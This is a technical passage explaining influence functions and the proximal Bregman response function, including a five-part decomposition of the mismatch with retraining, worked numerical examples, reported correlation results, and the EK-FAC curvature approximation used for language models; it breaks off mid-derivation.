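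The influence function is exact only for the slope of the response at $\epsilon = 0$. Removing an example changes $\epsilon$ by a finite amount, over which the response may be curved, and LiSSA and EK-FAC add further errors.

Bae and colleagues first reached the formula by a longer route. They differentiated the PBO for linear models, where $G$ equals the Hessian of the training loss. For neural networks they then simplified the objective itself. They replaced the outputs with their linear approximation, $y_i^s + J_i(\theta-\theta^s)$, and the loss with its quadratic expansion,

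$$\ell_i(y) \approx \ell_i(y_i^s) + \nabla\ell_i(y_i^s)^\top(y-y_i^s) + \tfrac12(y-y_i^s)^\top H_i(y-y_i^s).$$

The divergence of this quadratic is $\tfrac12 (\theta-\theta^s)^\top J_i^\top H_i J_i(\theta-\theta^s)$. They also replaced the loss on $z$ with its tangent in the parameters. Up to a constant, the resulting linearized PBO is

$$Q_{\text{lin}}(\theta,\epsilon) = \tfrac12(\theta-\theta^s)^\top(G+\lambda I)(\theta-\theta^s) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s)^\top(\theta-\theta^s).$$

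Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\theta = \theta^s - \epsilon(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) restates this version with the sign convention used here. (Readers who check the original should know that Bae and colleagues leave out the factor $\tfrac12$ in the quadratic expansion, and in some appendix formulas the square on the distance penalty. The result needs both.)

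Grosse and colleagues apply the implicit function theorem directly to the PBO. This derivation is shorter and shows that the restriction to linear models was unnecessary. The longer derivation is still useful because it identifies a problem that the influence formula solves exactly for every $\epsilon$. The formula's prediction differs from the true PBRF only to the extent that the linearized problem differs from the full one. Near $\theta^s$ and $\epsilon = 0$ the two objectives agree up to second order, which is why their responses have the same slope.

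### Removing an example

If $z$ is a training example, its loss appears twice in the PBO, once inside its own divergence with weight $1/N$ and once with weight $\epsilon$. At removal, where $\epsilon = -1/N$, these cancel. Let $y_z$ be the outputs on $z$. All that remains of the example, apart from a constant, is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\nabla\ell_z(y_z^s)^\top\big(y_z(\theta)-y_z^s\big).$$

This term is linear in the outputs, so it adds no curvature in output space. It pushes the outputs on $z$ in the direction that increases the loss, and the push depends on how badly $\theta^s$ fits the example. For squared error, the push is proportional to the residual $y_z^s - t$ and points away from the target. For cross-entropy, it lowers the score of the correct class and raises the scores of the others. The remaining $N-1$ divergences and the distance penalty counteract it. If the network fits the example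 perfectly, the push is zero and removing the example does not change the parameters.

For a linear model with squared error, the minimizer at removal satisfies

$$\left(G - \frac{1}{N}J_z^\top J_z + \lambda I\right)(\hat\theta-\theta^s) = \frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

The influence formula gives the same equation without the subtraction, so it still includes the removed example's contribution to $G$. This is why it wrongly predicted $-1.2$ in the earlier example of deleting the 10 from the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. There $G = 1$, and the 10 contributes $\tfrac15$ of it. The PBRF subtracts that contribution and gives $-1.2/0.8 = -1.5$, which matches the true effect of retraining because the model has converged and there is no damping ($\lambda = 0$).

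The same cancellation makes the PBRF sensitive to interactions between examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) defines the PBO for a group by summing its members' weighted losses, and uses the resulting nonlinear response as the reference for evaluating estimators. The slope at $\epsilon = 0$ is still the sum of the members' individual slopes. But at $\epsilon = -1/N$, the whole group's curvature cancels at once, so when two near-duplicates are removed, neither remains to constrain the prediction. The additivity that critics object to is therefore a property of the first-order estimate, not of the PBRF.

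For removal, the PBO may also have no minimum. A minimum is guaranteed when $\epsilon > 0$ and the loss is continuous and never negative, because the distance penalty eventually outweighs any gain from moving further away. But suppose we remove $z$, and the output on $z$ is the product of three weights that don't affect any other example. Once the weights are large, doubling all three multiplies the output by eight but the penalty by only about four. With the right signs, the linear term therefore eventually outgrows the penalty, and the objective decreases without limit.

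This doesn't affect the slope, which depends only on the solution near $\theta^s$ for small $\epsilon$. The implicit function theorem guarantees that solution because $G+\lambda I$ is positive definite. For larger changes, Bae and colleagues assume that the minimizer exists and is unique. In practice, they use the solution that an optimizer reaches from $\theta^s$ as the PBRF. They trained on the PBO for half as many epochs as the original run and, for most networks, at a tenth of the original learning rate. The PBRF in an experiment could therefore depend slightly on the optimizer and on when the run ends.

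### How λ weights the directions

Along a principal direction of $G$ with curvature $h$, the damped formula multiplies the gradient by $1/(h+\lambda)$. The table gives this multiplier for three curvatures.

| Curvature $h$ | No damping | $\lambda = 0.001$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | 5 | 0.099 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 | 9.9 | 0.100 |
| 0 | undefined | 1,000 | 10 | 0.100 |

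With $\lambda = 0.001$, Bae and colleagues' usual value, damping hardly affects the direction with curvature 0.1. It halves the multiplier for the direction whose curvature equals $\lambda$ and caps the multiplier for a flat direction at 1,000. EK-FAC applies this rule directly. It estimates the eigenvalues of $G$ and, as Grosse and colleagues explain, adds $\lambda$ to each. Dixon and colleagues let $\lambda$ differ between weight matrices, which corresponds to a PBO with a separate distance penalty for each matrix.

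A direction has high curvature here if a small step along it changes many of the predictions on the training data or changes some of them a lot, and the divergences penalize such a step heavily. Dixon and colleagues therefore interpret the scores to mean that an example is influential if giving it more weight shifts the measurement a lot while requiring relatively little change to the model's existing behaviour.

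In a perfectly flat direction, a small step leaves the training predictions unchanged to first order, and only the distance penalty resists it. Any gradient component in that direction is multiplied by 1,000 and could dominate the scores. The gradient of a training example $z$ has no such component, at least with squared error or softmax cross-entropy, because a direction that leaves the predictions on every training example unchanged also leaves the loss on $z$ unchanged. The gradient of an example from outside the training set may have one. Nearly flat directions remain a concern in both cases.

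As $\lambda$ grows, the multipliers become equal. At $\lambda = 10$ those in the table differ by about 1%, and the score is close to

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

This is a gradient dot product, scaled by a constant that doesn't affect the ranking of examples. The same comparison gave misleading results in Koh and Liang's test on handwritten 1s and 7s. So a very large $\lambda$ removes the information about curvature, although the result is still the exact slope of a PBRF for a network whose parameters can hardly move.

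Bae and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.000001 to 0.5 for a multilayer perceptron trained on a tenth of MNIST. Raising $\lambda$ made the linear system easier to solve and kept the parameters nearer to $\theta^s$, where the first-order estimate is more accurate. It also moved the response further from that of a network whose weights can move freely away from $\theta^s$. As critics point out, each value of $\lambda$ thus defines a different response.

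### Why proponents leave out further training

Bae and colleagues' main argument for the PBRF is that the effect of further training gets in the way when someone wants to know what one example does. In one illustration, they remove a point in the corner of a partly trained classifier's data. The influence estimate shifts the decision boundary near that point. Retraining changes the boundary everywhere, because the classifier keeps learning to fit the other points.

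The nuisance can reverse the ranking of two examples. Suppose training on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 stops at $\theta^s = 3$, before reaching the mean of 4. Deleting the 10 and training to convergence gives 2.5, a change of $-0.5$. Deleting the 4 instead gives 4, a change of $+1$. By this measure, the 4 matters twice as much as the 10. But training to convergence on all five numbers also gives 4, so the whole change of $+1$ comes from further training. Compared with that converged value, deleting the 10 has an effect of $-1.5$ and deleting the 4 has none.

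The PBRF with $\lambda = 0$ gives $-1.75$ for the 10 and $-0.25$ for the 4. This restores the ranking but doesn't match the baseline exactly, because the PBRF measures each number's effect on the model that stopped at 3, while the baseline measures its effect on a model that has reached the mean. That difference is a reason to prefer the PBRF for explaining the stopped model, and the baseline when training will be finished.

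Bae and colleagues tested the baseline method on multilayer perceptrons for four datasets. They continued training once on the full data and once without the example, and added the difference between the two results to $\theta^s$. They then compared the resulting changes in test loss with influence estimates, computed here with the full Hessian instead of $G$. For ordinary warm-start retraining, the Pearson correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Subtracting the effect of further training raised them to between 0.52 and 0.92, which supports the claim that further training causes much of the disagreement. The PBRF still agreed better with the estimates on all four datasets.

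Noise may be one reason for the remaining difference. At a minimum of the ordinary loss, the gradients of the training examples average to zero, but each one is usually nonzero. Minibatch training therefore keeps moving the parameters, and two runs with different batch orders drift apart. In the PBO, each example's divergence has zero gradient at $\theta^s$, so at $\epsilon = 0$ an optimizer that starts there stays there in any batch order, provided that the network has no random components such as dropout. When $\epsilon$ changes, the parameters start to move only because of the reweighted example. This also weakens the objection that isolating one example takes an impractical number of runs, because Bae and colleagues needed one PBO run per example and used the original network as the baseline.

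They add that earlier studies reduced the disagreement by using strong regularization or training to convergence, and people often do neither with the networks they want to explain. The PBRF can start from any network, so the case for it is strongest when the network is fixed and the question is how a single example affects it.

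## Different question or estimation error: splitting the mismatch into five parts

An influence estimate can disagree with retraining because the computation is inaccurate or because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. To measure how much each contributes, Bae and colleagues define a sequence of objectives that starts with retraining from scratch and ends with the computed estimate. Each step changes one thing, so the distance between the solutions before and after it measures the effect of that change.

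| Stage | What the optimizer minimizes | Starting point | Distance from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Training loss without $z$ | Original initialization | – |
| Warm start | Training loss without $z$ | $\theta^s$ | Warm-start gap |
| Proximal | Training loss without $z$, plus the distance penalty | $\theta^s$ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | The PBO | $\theta^s$ | Non-convergence gap |
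| Linearized PBRF | The linearized PBO | $\theta^s$ | Linearization error |
| Influence estimate | Nothing: LiSSA approximates the solution of the linearized PBO | $\theta^s$ | Solver error |

The warm-start gap exists because a network can have many minima. Damping causes the proximity gap, and replacing the training loss with the output divergences causes the non-convergence gap. Linearization error comes from treating the outputs as linear and the loss as quadratic. Solver error comes from running LiSSA for a limited number of rounds on small batches.

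Bae and colleagues call the effects of the starting point, damping and unfinished training "gaps" because each separates the correct answers to two different questions. They call the other two parts "errors" because these separate the estimate from the PBRF, which they regard as the question that influence functions answer. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, however, calls all five error sources, and *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* describes the causes of the three gaps as the main sources of unreliability. The survey's wording is correct for someone who wants to know the result of retraining, since any departure from that result is then an error. Measuring the five distances can show where the mismatch arises, but is not enough to decide which question to ask.

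*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) divides the problem differently, tracing the poor match with retraining to five assumptions that are problematic for large networks. The advantage of Bae and colleagues' chain is that one can compute the solution at every stage and measure how far apart the solutions are.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has one parameter and predicts $y = \theta$ for every example, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-t)^2$. The ten training targets have a mean of 3, but training stopped at $\theta^s = 2.5$. We remove an example with target 12, so $\epsilon = -\tfrac1{10}$, and set $\lambda = 0.5$.

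The other nine targets have a mean of 2. The loss has a single minimum, so retraining gives 2.000 from either starting point. For the proximal objective, setting the gradient to zero gives

$$0.9(\theta-2) + 0.5(\theta-2.5) = 0,$$

and so $\theta = 2.179$. The PBO replaces the pull towards the targets with a pull towards the current prediction of 2.5:

$$(\theta-2.5) - 0.1(\theta-12) + 0.5(\theta-2.5) = 0,$$

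which gives $\theta = 1.821$. In the influence formula, $G = 1$ and the gradient of the loss on the removed example is $2.5 - 12 = -9.5$, so the estimate is $2.5 - 0.1 \times 9.5/1.5 = 1.867$.

| Stage | $\theta$ | Change from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 2.000 | – |
| Warm start | 2.000 | 0 |
| Proximal | 2.179 | +0.179 |
| PBRF | 1.821 | −0.357 |
| Linearized PBRF | 1.867 | +0.045 |
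| Influence estimate | 1.867 | 0 |

There is no warm-start gap because the minimum is unique, and no solver error because we can divide by 1.5 exactly. The linearization error exists because the formula keeps the removed example's curvature.

Retraining from $\theta^s$ changes the parameter by $-0.5$, the sum of two opposite effects. Training to convergence on all ten targets would raise $\theta$ from 2.5 to 3, a change of $+0.5$. Removing the target of 12 then lowers it from 3 to 2, a change of $-1.0$. The non-convergence gap comes entirely from the unfinished training. At 2.5, the gradient of the training loss has size 0.5, and dividing it by the curvature of the proximal objective, 1.4, gives a gap of 0.357. This gap would be the same whichever of the ten examples we removed.

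The changes also partly cancel. Their sizes add up to 0.58, but the estimate is only 0.13 from the retraining result. Bae and colleagues therefore treat the sum of the five distances as an upper bound on the mismatch.

The sizes of the gaps also depend on the order of the stages. If we replaced the training loss before adding the distance penalty, $\theta$ would go from 2.000 to 1.444 and then to 1.821. The non-convergence gap would grow to 0.556 and the proximity gap to 0.377. The two errors would stay the same, because both orders arrive at the PBRF. So the decomposition establishes the errors' share of the mismatch more firmly than it does the split among the gaps.

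### The measured sizes

Bae and colleagues applied the decomposition to logistic regression, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), an autoencoder, several convolutional networks and a small Transformer language model. For each, they trained a base network on all the data and then removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. Starting from $\theta^s$, they trained on each objective for half as many epochs as the original run. According to the appendix, the cold-start runs lasted one and a half times as long as the original run, so the cold-start and warm-start networks trained for equally long and differed in whether the example was present during the original epochs.

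They measured each distance in the network's outputs, taking the average Euclidean distance over the training set. These are some of the results.

| Network and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
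| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The networks have different kinds and numbers of outputs, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. In every row except logistic regression, where every distance rounds to zero, the gaps add up to much more than the errors. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates mostly approximate a different quantity from the one people assumed, and do so accurately.

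The Transformer fits this conclusion least well. Its linearization error of 5.0 and solver error of 3.3 make up about 5% of the total, a small but not negligible share. It was also the only language model tested, and it had just two layers and ten epochs of training. For AlexNet, the solver error is larger than the proximity gap, so not every gap exceeds every error.

The largest gap differs between networks. For AlexNet, almost all of the mismatch comes from the starting point. For the Transformer, unfinished training contributes the most, which makes sense because Bae and colleagues stopped it early to avoid overfitting. The gaps also vary in size between removals. For the MLP on MNIST, the warm-start gap has a mean of 0.208 and a reported spread of 0.732, so a few of the 20 removals probably account for most of that gap.

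Some of the gaps may also be partly noise. LeNet and AlexNet used the same data and the same damping constant, 0.001, yet the proximity gap is 5.393 for LeNet and 0.001 for AlexNet. Such a weak penalty may have had little direct effect on LeNet, and the gap may instead have come from small differences between the two training runs that grew over many steps. The table has no control for this, but one could train LeNet twice on the same objective with different batch orders and measure the distance between the results. If that distance were close to 5, the gap wouldn't reflect a different question.

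### Why a small distance to the PBRF proves little

The PBRF and the influence estimate must be close to each other because both are very close to $\theta^s$, even if they lie in unrelated directions from it. Removing one of thousands of examples barely changes the PBO, and its other two terms hold the network near $\theta^s$. The influence estimate also starts at $\theta^s$ and moves a short distance. This objection follows from how Bae and colleagues built the PBRF, though they don't raise it.

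The worked example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose there are 6,000 targets instead of ten, about a tenth the size of MNIST, and the mean, $\theta^s$, $\lambda$ and the removed target stay the same. Removing the 12 now moves the PBRF by only 0.00106, but the non-convergence gap is still 0.333 because the training is just as unfinished as before. An estimator that ignores the data and always predicts no change would therefore differ from the PBRF by only 0.00106, less than 1/300 of the gap. In a table like the one above, this useless estimator would appear to have negligible error.

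A better comparison would divide each error by the distance the PBRF moves from $\theta^s$. An estimator that predicts no change would then have a relative error of 100%, while the influence formula's relative error in this example is about 0.01%. Bae and colleagues' table doesn't give that distance. In several rows the linearization error rounds to 0.000, and the distance could be almost as small.

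The measurement of solver error has a related problem. The linearized PBRF was found by training on its objective for a fixed number of epochs, so a difference between that result and LiSSA's could come from either method. Agreement could partly reflect that both stop before reaching the exact solution.

The gaps still show that the changes in outputs after retraining come mostly from the starting point, the missing penalty, further training or noise. But to find out whether the influence formula predicts the PBRF well, we need a test that an estimator can fail even when the changes are small.

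### Correlations in test loss

Correlation is such a test, because an estimator that predicts the same change for every example has no correlation with the actual changes, however close its predictions are. Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes under cold-start retraining, warm-start retraining and the PBRF. They used Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line. For logistic regression, the correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.999. For networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, the results were as follows.

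| Network | Pearson, PBRF | Pearson, warm start | Pearson, cold start | Spearman, PBRF | Spearman, warm start | Spearman, cold start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.98 | 0.22 | −0.55 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 | 0.32 | −0.19 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.51 | −0.16 | 0.99 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 | −0.28 | 0.45 | 0.77 | −0.51 | −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.09 | −0.06 |

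For all five networks, the influence estimates correlate more strongly with the PBRF than with either kind of retraining. This is the best evidence for Bae and colleagues' claim, because a high correlation requires getting the relative effects of different examples right, which staying close to $\theta^s$ doesn't guarantee.

The rank correlations are lower. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF is 0.93, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.52. This can happen when the formula predicts a few large removal effects well but orders the many small ones poorly. Basu and colleagues saw something similar when they compared estimates with retraining, where agreement was worse for examples with middling scores. So for LeNet, the estimates may identify the examples that matter most to the PBRF, but they aren't reliable for ranking all the examples.

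The number of removals also limits how precisely the correlations can be estimated. If each correlation uses 20 independent removals, the 95% confidence interval for LeNet's rank correlation of 0.52 with the PBRF runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The interval for its rank correlation of 0.25 with warm-start retraining runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. These intervals overlap so much that LeNet's rank correlations alone give little reason to prefer the PBRF. For the MLP, the interval around the Pearson correlation of 0.98 is about 0.95 to 0.99, far above any plausible correlation with retraining.

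Bae and colleagues' tables also disagree in places, without explanation. For an MLP on MNIST, the Spearman correlation with the PBRF is 0.99 in one table and 0.91 in another, although the warm-start figures are identical. The Pearson correlation with cold-start retraining is −0.55 in one and −0.10 in the other. These differences don't change the overall pattern, but they are a reason not to read much into the second decimal place.

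The choice of curvature matrix makes a modest difference. With the full Hessian of the training loss instead of $G$, the MLPs' influence estimates had rank correlations with the PBRF of 0.71 to 0.88 across four datasets, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 using $G$. This is expected from the derivation, since $G$ gives the exact slope of the PBRF and the full Hessian doesn't. Because the difference is modest, replacing the Hessian with $G$ doesn't explain the good agreement on its own.

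### Separating removal from longer training

Unfinished training could cause a low correlation here because the measurement is a test loss, and further training can change how that loss responds to the parameters. In the worked example, unfinished training doesn't affect the correlation because it adds the same constant, 0.357, to the proximal result for every removed example.

Suppose the ten targets also include a 2 and a 4, and we measure the loss on a test example with target 2.75. At $\theta^s = 2.5$ the prediction is too low. Removing the 4 lowers it further, so the influence formula predicts a higher test loss. Removing the 2 raises the prediction, so the formula predicts a lower test loss. Retraining to convergence has the opposite effects. Without the 4, $\theta$ becomes 2.889 and the test loss falls from 0.031 to 0.010. Without the 2, $\theta$ becomes 3.111 and the test loss rises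 to 0.065. The signs flip because the further training moves the prediction above 2.75, where lowering it reduces the test loss.

This is why it isn't enough to train longer on the full data and subtract the resulting test loss. For a given test example, that subtracts the same number from every result, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The baseline, which Bae and colleagues call two-stage leave-one-out retraining, avoids this by subtracting parameters before computing the test loss. In the example, removing the 4 gives $2.5 + (2.889 - 3) = 2.389$ and a test loss of 0.065. Removing the 2 gives 2.611 and a test loss of 0.010. Both changes now have the sign that the influence formula predicts.

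In their experiments with MLPs, this method improved the rank correlations with the influence estimates as well as the Pearson correlations.

| Dataset | Warm start | Two-stage | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | −0.14 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

Two-stage retraining is informative because it uses the ordinary training loss, with no divergences or distance penalty. It takes from the PBRF only the decision to measure the effect around $\theta^s$, so it is less open to the objection that Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF to agree with the influence formula.

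The two-stage correlations are still well below those of the PBRF on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Noise, damping or nonlinear effects could contribute to this gap. Even without noise, the two methods don't estimate exactly the same quantity. In the worked example, removing the 12 gives 1.5 by the two-stage method, while the PBRF gives 1.444 without damping and 1.821 with $\lambda = 0.5$.

### What makes each part larger or smaller

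If the decomposition is right, changing one training condition should affect the corresponding gap or error. Bae and colleagues tested this on an MLP, usually with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on a tenth of MNIST.

Lengthening the original training run from 100 to 9,000 epochs reduced the non-convergence gap. This is the most direct confirmation that the gap measures what it is meant to, since the leftover gradient should shrink as the network converges. Widening the layers from 16 to 8,192 units reduced the linearization error, which agrees with earlier findings that wide networks behave more like linear models. There was no strong relationship with depth between 1 and 15 layers, whereas Basu and colleagues had found worse agreement in deeper networks.

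Stronger weight decay reduced all five components. This fits the theory, because weight decay makes the loss surface more bowl-shaped, and it also fits Basu and colleagues' results on MNIST. Their mixed results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the effect may not hold for every network.

Removing between 10% and 90% of the training set sharply increased both the linearization error and the warm-start gap. Removing a tenth of the data changes the training set hundreds of times more than removing one of 6,000 examples, but the influence formula still extrapolates in a straight line from $\epsilon = 0$. So the good results for single examples don't automatically carry over to large groups, even when the PBRF is the target.

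Stronger damping reduces the linearization and solver errors but widens the proximity gap. In the worked example, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10 cuts the linearization error from 0.045 to 0.0008 and increases the proximity gap from 0.179 to 0.459. Raising $\lambda$ can therefore make an influence estimate more accurate in Bae and colleagues' sense, because the PBRF becomes easier to approximate, while also moving the PBRF further from retraining. Low error is reassuring only if there is also a reason to care about the PBRF at that particular $\lambda$.

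The line between damping and solver error isn't sharp either. Bae and colleagues cite earlier work which found that stopping LiSSA early has the same kind of effect as extra damping. Along a direction with curvature $h$, running LiSSA for $T$ rounds multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{1-\left(1-\alpha(h+\lambda)\right)^T}{h+\lambda}$$

instead of $1/(h+\lambda)$. Take $\lambda = 0.001$, $T = 5{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, which are within the settings that they used for MLPs. For a nearly flat direction with $h = 0.0001$, the exact multiplier is 909, but LiSSA gives about 49. An exact solver would need $\lambda \approx 0.02$ to produce the same result, twenty times the stated value. Directions with high curvature are hardly affected. So when researchers report a value of $\lambda$, the effective damping can be much stronger in the directions where it matters most.

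Confusing a different question with estimation error has already led to one mistaken conclusion. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradients, another iterative solver. Bae and colleagues found that the difference arose because the software applied different damping strengths to the two methods, which gave them different proximal objectives.

### Comparisons where exact answers are available

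For deep networks, it is hard to tell a different question from a bad estimate because nobody can compute the exact answers. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a model simple enough to solve almost exactly. The paper defines an influence question by the measurement, the change made to a training example, and the process that turns this change into a new model. Specification mismatch is the disagreement that results when two methods differ in any of these. If the methods share all three, any disagreement is approximation error. Bae and colleagues' gaps are mismatches in the process.

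They trained a regularized logistic regression on 20,000 FashionMNIST images and ranked 1,000 training examples for each of 1,000 test queries. They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of examples the same way and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The process made the largest difference. Ranking examples by the effect of a single gradient step gave an order almost unrelated to the one from the inverse-Hessian response ($\tau = 0.043$). Taking five steps instead of one made little difference ($\tau = 0.957$). A single small step gives nearly the same ranking as an influence formula with very large damping, where only the gradient dot product remains. This comparison therefore resembles an extreme proximity gap, in a fully trained model with one minimum. It supports Bae and colleagues' premise that two methods can disagree almost completely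 without either being inaccurate, and it confirms that the choice of $\lambda$ can determine the ranking.

The size of the change also mattered. Removing an example and giving it slightly more weight had nearly opposite effects, as the linear formula predicts. After adjusting the signs, the rankings agreed with $\tau = 0.980$ when the added weight was 0.00001, but only 0.771 when it was 0.1. If the training loss is an average, a weight of 0.1 amounts to adding 2,000 copies of the example. Li and colleagues then compared the inverse-Hessian score with the result of reoptimizing under the same added weight. Agreement fell as the weight grew, and since the question was the same for both, this drop is purely linearization error. It matches the sharp rise in linearization error that Bae and colleagues found when they removed more data.

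Li and colleagues also varied the measurement, which Bae and colleagues' chain keeps fixed. They ranked examples by their exact effect on the test loss and by their exact effect on the score of the correct class, and the two rankings correlated at only $\tau = 0.408$. In another test, they used LiSSA to find wrong labels in a CIFAR-10 training set where 20% were wrong. When they measured the loss on trusted examples, 65% of the top-ranked tenth were mislabelled. This rose to 78% with the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, and fell to 49% with the score of the correct class alone. Someone could therefore estimate the PBRF perfectly and still get poor results by choosing the wrong measurement.

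The logistic regression has no warm-start or non-convergence gap, so it can't show how large these gaps are in a deep network. Li and colleagues also ran a smaller check on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The rankings from removing an example and from upweighting it were unrelated, with $\tau$ of −0.052 and 0.060 at two weights. The signs agreed for only 5% and 11% of examples, far below the 50% expected by chance.

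Unfinished training could produce this pattern. If the network hadn't converged, reoptimizing it would change the test loss in the same direction whether the example was downweighted or upweighted. Reversing the sign of one effect to make the two comparable would then make nearly all the signs disagree, and the ranking would depend on the small differences that remained. Li and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but one could test it by reoptimizing the network on the unchanged data and checking whether the test loss changes by a similar amount.

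## The proximal Bregman response as a benchmark, from small networks to language models

Retraining is a poor way to compare two influence estimators on a network that hasn't finished training, because the effects of further training can hide the differences between them. The PBRF gives them a common target. To compute it, one changes the weight of one example, minimizes the PBO starting from $\theta^s$, and records how the measurement changes. The optimizer needs only losses and gradients, so the computation uses no curvature matrix. If an estimator relies on a crude approximation of $G$ or stops its solver too early, its scores should disagree with the PBRF.

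The PBO doesn't depend on the measurement either, so one optimization per training example gives the reference for every test point and every estimator at a given $\lambda$.

Grosse and colleagues needed such a reference because they wanted to apply influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Retraining even the smallest model with individual text sequences left out would have taken too much compute, and they accepted Bae and colleagues' argument that the formula does not approximate retraining. They also needed a new estimator, because LiSSA has to repeat its long iteration for each measurement and they wanted to study dozens of prompts. They measured the log-probability of a given completion after a given prompt, so a positive score means that giving a training sequence more weight makes the completion more likely.

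### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Martens and Grosse developed the basic version, K-FAC, in 2015 to speed up optimization, and George and colleagues added the eigenvalue correction in 2018. Both replace the iterative solver with a compact model of $G$ that is fitted once and then takes little compute to invert.

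The fit relies on estimating $G$ with ordinary gradients. For a model with softmax outputs and cross-entropy loss, $H_y$ equals the covariance of $p - t$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $t$ is a label drawn from them. So one can draw labels from the model, backpropagate the loss on them, and average the outer products $\tilde g \tilde g^\top$ of the resulting gradients $\tilde g$, which Grosse and colleagues call pseudo-gradients.

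The labels must be sampled from the model, not taken from the data. Take a two-class model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.7. The curvature of its loss with respect to the difference between the two class scores is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Averaging the squared gradient over labels sampled from the model gives the same number, $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, whereas using only the true label would give $0.3^2 = 0.09$. For a language model, the input is real text, but the next token (a word or part of a word) used as the label at each position is sampled from the model's predictions.

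$G$ is too large to store in full, so K-FAC keeps one block for each layer and sets the entries that link different layers to zero. This loses information about interactions between layers. For example, if a change in one layer cancels the effect of a change in another, the predictions barely move and the combined change has low curvature under the true $G$. The block version gives it high curvature because it adds the curvatures of the two separate changes.

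Even a single block is too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries. But the gradient of a layer's weights has a simple structure. If $a$ is the vector of inputs to the layer and $b$ is the pseudo-gradient with respect to its outputs, the pseudo-gradient for the weights is the outer product of $b$ and $a$. Written as one long vector, it is the Kronecker product $a \otimes b$, which multiplies every entry of $a$ by the whole of $b$. The block is therefore

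$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes bb^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[bb^\top\right] = A \otimes B.$$

The approximation replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages, which would be exact if $a$ and $b$ were independent. In the example, $A$ has 1 million entries and $B$ has 16 million. The inverse of $A \otimes B$ is $A^{-1} \otimes B^{-1}$, so it is enough to invert the two small matrices. Applying the inverse to a gradient means computing $B^{-1} V A^{-1}$, where $V$ is the gradient arranged as a matrix with the shape of the layer's weights.

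The eigenvalue correction removes part of K-FAC's error when $a$ and $b$ are not independent. For example, suppose a layer has a single weight, and $a$ and $b$ both have magnitude 1 on half the data and 3 on the other half. Then $A = B = 5$ and K-FAC estimates the curvature as 25, while the true value is $(1 + 81)/2 = 41$. If large inputs coincided with small gradients instead, K-FAC would still give 25, but the true value would be 9.

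EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of $A \otimes B$, which are Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of $A$ and $B$, and discards the eigenvalues. For each eigenvector $u_i$ it measures the curvature directly from the pseudo-gradients:

$$\Lambda_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(u_i^\top \tilde g)^2\right].$$

In the example with one weight, this gives the correct 41 or 9. In a larger layer, each $\Lambda_i$ is right for its own direction, but the method still ignores interactions between directions.

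This correction is especially helpful for language models, because the same weights process every token in a sequence and the gradient is a sum over tokens. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the average squared gradient along a direction is 512 times that of one token if the tokens' pseudo-gradients are independent, and $512^2$, or about 262,000, times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expected the correlation between tokens to vary by direction. Directions related to grammatical roles might be almost independent from token to token, while those related to a document's topic would be strongly correlated, so no single rescaling factor could account for both. They therefore fitted $A$ and $B$ as if the tokens were independent, then used the gradients summed over tokens to fit $\Lambda$.

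With $\lambda$ added to each eigenvalue, the damped inverse for one layer is

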